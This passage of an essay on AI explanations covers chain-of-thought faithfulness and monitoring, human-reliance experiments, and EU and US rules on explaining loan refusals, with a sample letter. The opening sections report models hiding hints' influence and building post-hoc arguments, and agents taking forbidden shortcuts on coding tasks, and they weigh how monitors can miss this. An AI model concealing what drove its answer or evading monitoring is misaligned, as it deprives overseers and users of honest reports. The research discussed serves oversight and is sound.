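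Training on people's preferences may have a similar effect without any explicit penalty. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After training on example answers, the model often derived the right answer, pointed out that the hint disagreed and openly switched to the hinted answer. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed hints less often but was more likely to conceal their influence, and it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer as if it had reached that answer independently. The study covers one family of models, so it shows only that the problem can arise in ordinary training.

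Anyone who wants better explanations from a model should reward it for true ones, which requires an independent way to find out what affected the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by running a question with and without a cue. The training text then attributes the answer to the cue if the answer changed, and describes the cue as having no influence if it didn't. The lender could do the same with postcodes. But the model learns only from cues that somebody thought to test, and may not mention others.

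*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) controls what information the model can use without changing the model itself. A second model checks whether the explanation credits the hint. If not, the system removes the hint and answers again. A hint that changes the final answer must then appear in the explanation, so the score on the hint test is 100% by construction. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same text and that the second model never misjudges an explanation. A lender would also have to know which parts of a long file to treat as hints.

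### Whether partly faithful reasoning helps oversight

OpenAI's researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* in March 2025 that they had used one language model to read another's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, even when a weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored o3-mini. Chen and colleagues concluded more cautiously from the hint tests that reading a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

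Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can be useful even if the reasoning often omits what the agent did. Imagine 1,000 runs of an agent, of which 50 contain a forbidden shortcut, and suppose the reasoning mentions the shortcut in 60% of those. A monitor that catches every mention and raises no false alarms will flag 30 of the 50 and miss 20. About 2% of the 970 unflagged runs then contain a shortcut, compared with 5% of all runs. That reduction is worthwhile for a safety team, but it doesn't justify assuring a particular customer that nothing improper happened. If training then cut the 60% to 10%, the monitor would catch only 5 runs, and 4.5% of the rest would contain a shortcut, so an unflagged run would be only slightly less likely to contain one than a run picked at random.

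The case for monitoring a model's reasoning is strongest when a harmful act takes a lot of planning, because it is hard for the model to carry out the plan without writing it down. The case is weaker when a simple cue is enough to prompt the act, such as an email that reveals what the user would like to hear. Gema and colleagues found that access to the reasoning helped one recent monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the cue was in the user's own message.

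Monitoring may also get harder. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a benchmark of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth to reason partly outside the usual written sequence. A model that passes text through the same layers several times before writing a token can do more reasoning without writing it down, so hints that once forced it to write out its reasoning may no longer do so.

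Developers therefore have good reason to keep reading the reasoning and to avoid penalising it. They should repeat the hint test for each new model, including hints that arrive through tools, because the rate of disclosure and the point at which a model needs to write things down do not carry over from one model to the next.

### What to tell the user

A deployer can honestly tell a user what it has recorded, checked or tested, for example when an applicant asks why a lender's assistant replied as it did.

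| Statement to the applicant | What the lender needs |
|---|---|
| "Our formula refused the loan. The assistant only worded the letter." | A system in which this is true, and a log of the run |
| "The assistant found a debt of €12,000 in the credit register." | The log |
| "The lending guidance it cites does set this limit." | Someone who has read the guidance |
| "Without the loan officer's note, it recommended a manual check much less often." | Repeated runs with and without the note |
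| "The model wrote this reasoning before it answered. It may omit things that affected the answer." | The reasoning text |

The lender should not write "The assistant recommended a check because your income varies" if its only evidence is that the model gave this reason. It may pass on hint-test results from the provider's system card, but these describe the model in general, not this reply. An honest account should also include any of the lender's own instructions to the assistant that affected the answer, including any instruction to favour a sponsor's product.

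If a written rule or a separate filter blocks a request to the assistant, the lender can name the cause. If the model itself declines, the lender can only say so and offer to have a person review the request. That is acceptable for a question about opening hours. But if the lender let the language model decide who gets a loan, it would owe each refused applicant the true reasons, and it could not get them from a fluent chain of thought.

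## Testing whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be useless to its reader, or lead to a worse decision. Researchers have tested explanations on people by measuring several outcomes. The lender has to choose among them, because an explanation that improves one may leave another unchanged.

| Outcome | What the lender could find out |
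|---|---|
| Understanding | Can applicants predict whether a changed application would succeed? |
| Satisfaction | Do they rate the letter as clear and helpful? |
| Appropriate reliance | Do loan officers follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong? |
| Success in acting | Do refused applicants get mistakes corrected, or get a loan later? |

### Following good and bad advice

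Suppose loan officers decide 100 yes-or-no cases with the help of a model that is right in 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With explanations, the officers trust the model more, following 92 recommendations instead of 84, but they make just as many mistakes. They also become worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The gap between how often they follow each kind shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15.

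*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measures over-reliance as the share of faulty outputs that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of sound outputs that they reject. In the example, over-reliance rises from 60% to 80% and under-reliance falls from 10% to 5%. A test should report both rates, because overall accuracy also depends on how good the model is. If the model were right in 90 of 100 cases, people would make 4.5 more correct decisions on sound outputs and 2 fewer on faulty ones, so the explanations would look helpful. If it were right in 60, people would make 3 more correct decisions on sound outputs and 8 fewer on faulty ones.

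### Apartment prices and beer reviews

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight inputs, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The predictions were the same across conditions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

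People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its weights, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model badly overpriced the apartment by adding $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see that weight corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't.

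The probable cause was too much information. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout almost eliminated the difference. The result means a lender can't assume its officers will catch more mistakes because they can read the formula. It doesn't refute the case for readable models, since the experts who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia model were studying the model itself, while these participants were lay people pricing one apartment after another.

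Many earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the systems in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people defer to the system would have improved their results.

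Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. Together they reached 89% when the system displayed its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when a person wrote them.

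When the system was wrong, explaining its recommended answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews, possibly because most people could easily see the system's mistakes there.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In a 2023 trial in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an image showing which parts of the X-ray it relied on.

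A deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, though the trial was too small to exclude a benefit of up to about 7 points. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the explanation images plainly showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians still didn't recover the lost accuracy.

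*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but the second increase was not significant.

### Empty explanations

The photocopier experiment showed that people may accept a reason that explains nothing. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether satisfaction surveys can detect such reasons. Its 189 participants chose when imaginary Americans should start drawing their Social Security pensions to receive the most money in total. During practice, a third got real explanations, for example that a person with a long life ahead should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another third got empty ones, for example that filing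 at 70 would bring this person the most in the long run. The rest got none.

Everyone then took a test without help. The average error was 2.52 years after real explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. People who had received real explanations did significantly better than those who had received empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the software agent that gave the explanations. A lender that only asks applicants whether they liked its letter could therefore choose one with an empty explanation.

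### Explanations written by language models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check an answer for themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The figures below are derived from the accuracy measures they report.

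| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures are more favourable to explanations, since most of the extra acceptance was of right answers. Arguments on both sides were the only format that clearly increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

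People also often overlook what an explanation omits. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a model's moral judgement of a pictured situation, along with its reasoning. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% reported an error, compared with 66% when it contained invented details and only 39% when it skipped an essential step. When the reasoning was sound, 16% reported an error. A confident tone made people less likely to find errors but hardly changed how much they said they trusted the model. The difficulty of noticing omissions matters for chains of thought, which often leave out a hint that influenced the answer.

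The most favourable recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who received step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without the model, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

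But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and 80% of them were right, compared with 75% in the plain format. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer significant among cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, although that comparison leaves out the cases where the advice could make the most difference.

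Radiologists followed wrong advice 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step explanations, 25% to 31% of the time when it was a plain diagnosis, and 63% to 80% of the time when it was a list of five possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues think the explanations helped radiologists recognise mistakes, but the rates for explained and plain diagnoses are so similar that there is little sign the reasoning itself made them better at rejecting mistakes.

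### Results across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation. People working with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the system alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

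*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

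The new finding is a reason to keep testing explanations, but experiments that include them may differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers examined many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons. The gain is also measured against people who had no AI, so if a system is better than its users, an explanation that merely persuades them to follow it more often will produce such a gain.

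### What applicants do with advice

These experiments reveal little about refused applicants, who have no recommendation to accept or reject. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises studies in which people generally found counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important inputs, especially after an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual that didn't suit the person's needs could be worse than such a list.

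In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 participants had limits on how far they would change an income or a credit score, and rejected advice that exceeded them as infeasible. A lender could ask applicants for their limits before choosing which counterfactual to send.

These are opinions about advice, and people may like advice that they misunderstand. An applicant who reads that an income of €50,000 would have been enough will probably assume that €55,000 would be too. That is true of the three-feature formula, but a neural network might approve the applicant at €50,000 and refuse them at €55,000. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns about such inferences and proposes sending each counterfactual with an interpretation that is valid for the model used. To measure whether applicants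 can act on its advice successfully, a lender would have to find out what happened to them after they followed it.

### When explanations help

Explanations are most useful when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. A completed Sudoku, for example, is easy to check even for someone who couldn't have solved it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output gets harder to verify. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), an earlier study found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers from language models, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong ones.

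A loan officer who reads that a debt of €12,000 lowered the score can look up the debt in a minute, but can't judge from this explanation whether debt deserves a weight of 0.10. The X-ray images may have failed for a similar reason, since a clinician can't determine whether a patient has pneumonia from seeing that the model used the bones.

To benefit from an explanation, people also need to know the subject. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier research in which every kind of explanation was more or less ineffective for people with limited knowledge of the field. But knowledge only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, without explanations. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to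 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%.

How people work with the system also matters. In one experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price every apartment before they saw the model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the team's earlier experiments. Officers could likewise record a provisional decision before opening the model's recommendation.

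### A test the lender could run

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found that studies had about 309 participants on average, drew heavily on lay crowd workers and often simulated the AI. A lender should therefore test its own explanations on its own staff:

1. Choose the outcome and the pass mark before collecting any data. For loan officers the outcome should be correct decisions, with satisfaction recorded separately.
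2. Select 40 closed cases with known outcomes, including 10 in which the model was wrong. No applicant's loan then depends on the test.
3. Assign officers at random to four groups of 40. One group works without the model, one sees its recommendation and estimated probability, one also sees the explanation, and one sees a scrambled explanation instead.
4. Calculate R, the share of right recommendations that each group follows, and W, the share of wrong ones.
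5. Convert these into the accuracy to expect in normal use, a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W), where a is the share of cases the model normally gets right. This corrects for the unusual number of wrong recommendations in the test.
6. Reject the explanation if it doesn't improve accuracy over the probability alone, if it raises W by more than 5 percentage points, or if the scrambled version works just as well.

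The groups resemble those in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a loan approval experiment that compares no AI, AI alone and AI with four kinds of explanation. The scrambled version comes from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, which shuffled the contributions of different features without telling the doctors. The lender should tell its officers about the scrambling afterwards.

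Each group makes 400 decisions on wrong recommendations. If W were 60% in one group and 80% in another, the margin of error for the difference would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or about 6 percentage points. The real margin is larger because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so adding officers reduces it more than adding cases does. The explanations in the opening example would fail this test, because W rises by 20 points and accuracy stays at 80%. The lender should then stop showing them to officers as a decision aid, but it would still owe applicants the reasons for its decisions.

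Applicants need a different test. Some philosophers doubt that lay people can use explanations, and this test would also show whether they are right about this lender's letters. The lender could give 400 volunteers an invented applicant's papers, which correctly show a debt of €1,200, and a refusal based on a debt of €12,000. Half would get the current letter and half the new one. If 80 of the 200 who get the current letter find the mistake, and 120 of the 200 who get the new one, the new letter has raised the rate by 20 percentage points, give or take 10. The volunteers should also predict what the model would decide if the income or debt changed. Once the lender starts sending the new letter, it can record how many refused applicants follow the advice, apply again and get the loan.

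## Writing the explanation that the law requires

A letter that applicants understand may still leave out something the law entitles them to. If the hypothetical lender operates in the EU, most of its duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to organisations that use personal data, whatever they use it to decide, and the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies to consumer loans. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for cases that other EU laws do not cover.

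The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

| Rule | Who must act | When | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller | On collecting the data, or within a month if they come from elsewhere | Notice of automated decisions, their logic and their likely consequences |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller | Within a month of a request, as a rule | The data, their source, and an explanation of an automated decision |
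| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Controller | After a solely automated decision | Human intervention, and the chance to give their view and contest the decision |
| Directive, Article 18(9) | Lender | Without delay after a refusal | Notice of the refusal, of any automated assessment, and of how to contest it |
| Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender | On request | An explanation, a hearing and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | On request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

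### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculate scores and that banks make the decisions. The German agency SCHUFA took this position after a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

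In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it lacks the necessary information.

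The invented lender calculates its own scores, but it might argue that its loan officers make the decisions. They overruled the model in only 3% of cases last year. The SCHUFA judgment suggests that a court would ask how much the outcome depends on the score, not just who signs the letter. A low rate of overruling isn't conclusive, because careful officers may agree with a good model. The lender should therefore also keep records of what the officers examined.

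### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret.

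In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, Dun & Bradstreet. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, which did not enable her to understand her score. It provided nothing further after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision in court.

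The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. She had good reason to check it, because the information the agency gave her showed a very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

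The Vienna court asked the CJEU what an explanation must contain. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges reasoned from its purpose:

1. People have the right to give their view on an automated decision and to contest it.
2. They cannot do either effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision.
3. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result.
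4. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that people can understand which of their data it used.

In its press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court adds that people should also understand how the controller used the data.

Sending the algorithm does not meet this standard. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, and that the controller must explain a system even when it is complex. The hypothetical lender's formula is short, but an applicant who received only that would not learn that the lender had recorded a debt of €12,000.

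The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept information about how far different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation gives information of this kind. But this was a suggestion for one type of profiling, and a single counterfactual may not be enough, since one about income would not reveal a mistake about debt. Another part of Article 15 gives people the right to check their data, so the lender should provide the data as well as the counterfactuals.

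The CJEU also said that if Dun & Bradstreet had made a separate profile for the phone operator, CK was entitled to see it and to learn why it differed from the result she had been given. The invented lender should therefore save the inputs and the model version behind each refusal. If it recalculated the score when the applicant asked, it might explain a different score from the one that led to the refusal.

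### Who decides what stays secret

EU law treats information as a trade secret if people in the trade do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal such a secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide in advance, for every case, whether protecting the secret outweighs the right of access.

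A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. That person should still receive some information.

This procedure prevents companies from judging their own claims to secrecy, but it can take years. More than five years passed between the first court ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment. Someone who needs a loan this month gains little from it, so before a lender starts using a model, it should make sure it can disclose its reasons.

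### The new rules for consumer credit

Whether a decision is solely automated matters a great deal under the GDPR. But Article 18 of the European Union's revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies whenever the assessment of a consumer "involves" automated processing of personal data. A lender therefore owes an explanation even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

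If the applicant asks, the lender must clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant may also give their view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. In the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the European Union (2023) adds that the explanation should include the main variables and that a review need not lead to a loan. If the lender refuses a loan because of a credit database search, it should promptly tell the applicant the result of the search, the database consulted and the categories of data considered.

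The directive also bars lenders from using health data or information from social networks to assess consumers. A lender that truthfully explained a refusal by citing an applicant's online friends would reveal that it had broken this rule.

The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, the date announced in the European Commission's *Review of the Consumer Credit Directive (2008/48/EC) and new Directive 2023/2225*. It takes effect through national laws, which may be late or differ in detail. France adopted its main rules in September 2025 and added two decrees in 2026, according to Service Public's *Consumer credit* (2025). In January 2026 the Commission gave more than 20 countries two months to report their measures under new consumer finance laws, including this directive, according to MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026). An applicant generally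 cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the lender has to check the law in each country where it lends.

### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, such as one used for credit scoring. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

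Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore applies instead in credit scoring. That seems right for consumer loans. But a self-employed person who borrows for a business is not a consumer, and the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply if a loan officer really makes the decision. Article 86 could then be the borrower's only source of the right.

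It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Article 86 does not cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, so it arguably applies already. But it arguably has no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. A lender that already explains every refusal to the applicant does not need to wait for a court to settle the question.

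### How American notices differ

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender may not simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score.

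The rule applies to human and automated decisions alike. In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The duty comes from the regulation and does not depend on that guidance. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used and explain how to dispute errors in the report.

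American applicants often get reasons without having to ask, but the reasons can be very brief. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of employment" could be enough. Unlike EU law, Regulation B also gives applicants no general right to have a person review the decision.

The commentary allows several methods for choosing the principal reasons, and two of them can give different reasons for the same refusal. One compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, and the other with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. As calculated earlier, the first comparison makes time in the job the main reason for the invented applicant's refusal. Suppose people who barely passed have an average income of €42,000, debts of €7,000 and 1.5 years in their job. The applicant's income then contributes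 −0.12, debt −0.50 and time in the job −0.10, so the second comparison makes debt the main reason.

### A letter to the refused applicant

The invented lender could send the following letter. The right-hand column is for its own staff.

| Text of the letter | Rule it serves |
|---|---|
| "We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000." | Directive, Article 18(9): notice of refusal |
| "We used an automated assessment. A model estimated that you had a 35% chance of repaying, and we normally refuse below 50%. A loan officer could have overruled the model but did not." | Directive, Article 18(8) and (9); GDPR, Article 15(1)(h); AI Act, Article 86: role of the model |
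| "The model used your income of €40,000 (from your payslips), your debts of €12,000 (from the national credit register on 1 December) and your one year in your current job (from your application)." | GDPR, Article 15: data and source; Directive, recital 57: database |
| "Higher debts lower the estimate. A higher income or a longer time in a job raises it. We use these facts because they helped to predict which of our past borrowers repaid." | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h); Directive, Article 18(8): logic |
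| "Compared with our average applicant, your short time in your job counted most against you." | Directive, recital 56: main variables; AI Act, Article 86: main elements |
| "With everything else unchanged, we would have approved the loan if you had owed €6,000, earned €50,000 or spent four years in your job." | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), following the Austrian case |
| "If you change jobs to earn more, your time in the job starts again from zero." | No specific rule, but it stops the previous sentence from misleading |
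| "In tests, the model was wrong about 12 of every 100 past loans. We could not test it on people we had refused." | Directive, Article 18(8): risks |
| "If any of these figures is wrong, send us evidence. We will correct our records and assess you again." | GDPR, Article 16: correction |
| "You can ask Ms Berg, on the number below, to explain the assessment, to consider facts that the model did not use, such as savings, and to review the assessment and the decision. The review may not change the result." | GDPR, Article 22(3); Directive, Article 18(8) and (9), recital 56: review |
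| "You can complain to the data protection authority. The enclosed leaflet lists free debt advisers." | GDPR, Article 15: complaint; Directive, Article 18(9): debt advice |

The lender has to provide some of this information only on request. It makes sense to send everything at once, because applicants who do not know that the lender consulted a credit register may not think to ask about it. Ms Berg also needs the authority to reverse the refusal, or the review would be a formality.

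A rival could work out the lender's rule from the three alternative figures in the letter, so a lender that has sent thousands of these letters could hardly claim that the rule is a trade secret.

Compare the letter with this deficient one:

"We considered your application carefully but cannot offer you a loan. Our system gives equal weight to several financial factors. Your score was −0.6, calculated as −2.0 + 0.06 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years in job. We cannot provide further details because they are commercially confidential."

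The letter includes the complete formula but not the figures that the lender entered, so the applicant cannot spot an error in them. The claim about equal weight contradicts the formula. The letter also gives no source for the data and no way to obtain a review. The lender has decided that confidentiality outweighs the applicant's rights, a decision that belongs to the authority or a court.

### Ranking explanation methods against the AI Act

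If the lender used a neural network, it would need a post-hoc method to identify the main reasons for a decision. Sovrano and colleagues ranked ten such methods by how well they fit Article 86. They read the article as requiring an explanation of a single decision, given after the decision is made, that is faithful, stable and short. They give resistance to manipulation half as much weight as stability.

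They averaged their ratings for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. SHAP came first with (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80. Anchors scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to extract rules from a model, scored 0.67. By the same formula, the counterfactual method DiCE also gets (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.67.

Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking, but SHAP's lead depends on calculating its values exactly. If an approximate version got 3 out of 5 for faithfulness, its total would be 0.67, the same as DiCE's. Sovrano and colleagues caution that the scores do not prove legal compliance.

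The ranking is also of limited use for consumer loans, where the GDPR and the directive matter more than Article 86. DiCE loses points because its counterfactuals vary between runs, yet the CJEU suggested that information about the effect of different inputs might be enough. SHAP cannot reliably show an applicant what to change. A lender could use the ranking to choose methods to test, but should not cite a score of 0.80 in its defence.

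### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

Górski objects that a technical explanation can formally comply with the law without giving people what they need. Developers created most explanation methods to find faults in their models. Consumers need an explanation they can act on or use in a dispute, which a list of weights does not provide. He therefore argues that the right to an explanation must include a justification, which sets out the facts of the case, the applicable legal and contractual provisions, and an argument from them to the decision.

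The argument rests on a distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge must give legal reasons for a decision but need not describe which neurons fired while making it. A judge who consults an expert also can't just report that the expert has decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

He cites earlier studies in which lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. This is only indirect evidence about loan applicants, though they are unlikely to find the output easier to understand. European data protection guidelines give his position more support, since they call for controllers to explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent.

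Górski does not discuss the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which addresses part of his complaint. Under that judgment, a lender can no longer comply by handing over a formula, and its explanation must enable the applicant to contest the decision. But the CJEU did not require lenders to show that their rules are good.

A more serious weakness is that a justification on its own may have nothing to do with what caused the refusal. A lender whose model penalised a postcode could argue persuasively from the applicant's debts. The CJEU's requirement to describe the principles "actually applied" rules this out. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications, supported by logical rules, but acknowledges that the models may invent facts. Language models also argue well for answers they reached in some other way, so somebody would have to check each draft against the real cause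 of the refusal.

The lender should therefore find out which factors produced the refusal and then justify using them. It can easily justify considering debt, since repayments on €12,000 leave less money for a new loan. Considering time in the job is harder to justify to someone who recently changed jobs to care for a relative. The letter's statement that this input helped to predict repayment is true, but that person could reasonably reply that it doesn't show why the rule should apply to them. If the lender has no better answer, it should consider removing the input from the model.

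## Deciding whether loyalty to users is a separate principle

Even a true and well-justified explanation of a system does not settle whose interests the system should serve, so some authors want to add loyalty to the list of principles. Such lists grow easily. Floridi and colleagues added only explicability, while Michele Loi and colleagues would add three principles (control, transparency and accountability) instead. A new principle should be added only if it protects something that the others miss or guides choices that they leave open.

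### Whether explicability earned its place

Floridi and colleagues valued explicability as a means to the four principles of medical ethics, and Jessica Morley and colleagues likewise treat it as second-order, meaning that it concerns how to satisfy other principles. Critics reply that this makes it no principle at all:

1. A moral principle states an end worth pursuing for its own sake.
2. People want explanations so that they can avoid harm, choose freely or contest unfair treatment.
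3. Where none of these is at stake, as with a poor shopping suggestion, hardly anyone needs an explanation.
4. Explicability is therefore a condition for following the other principles, or a demand that follows from them.

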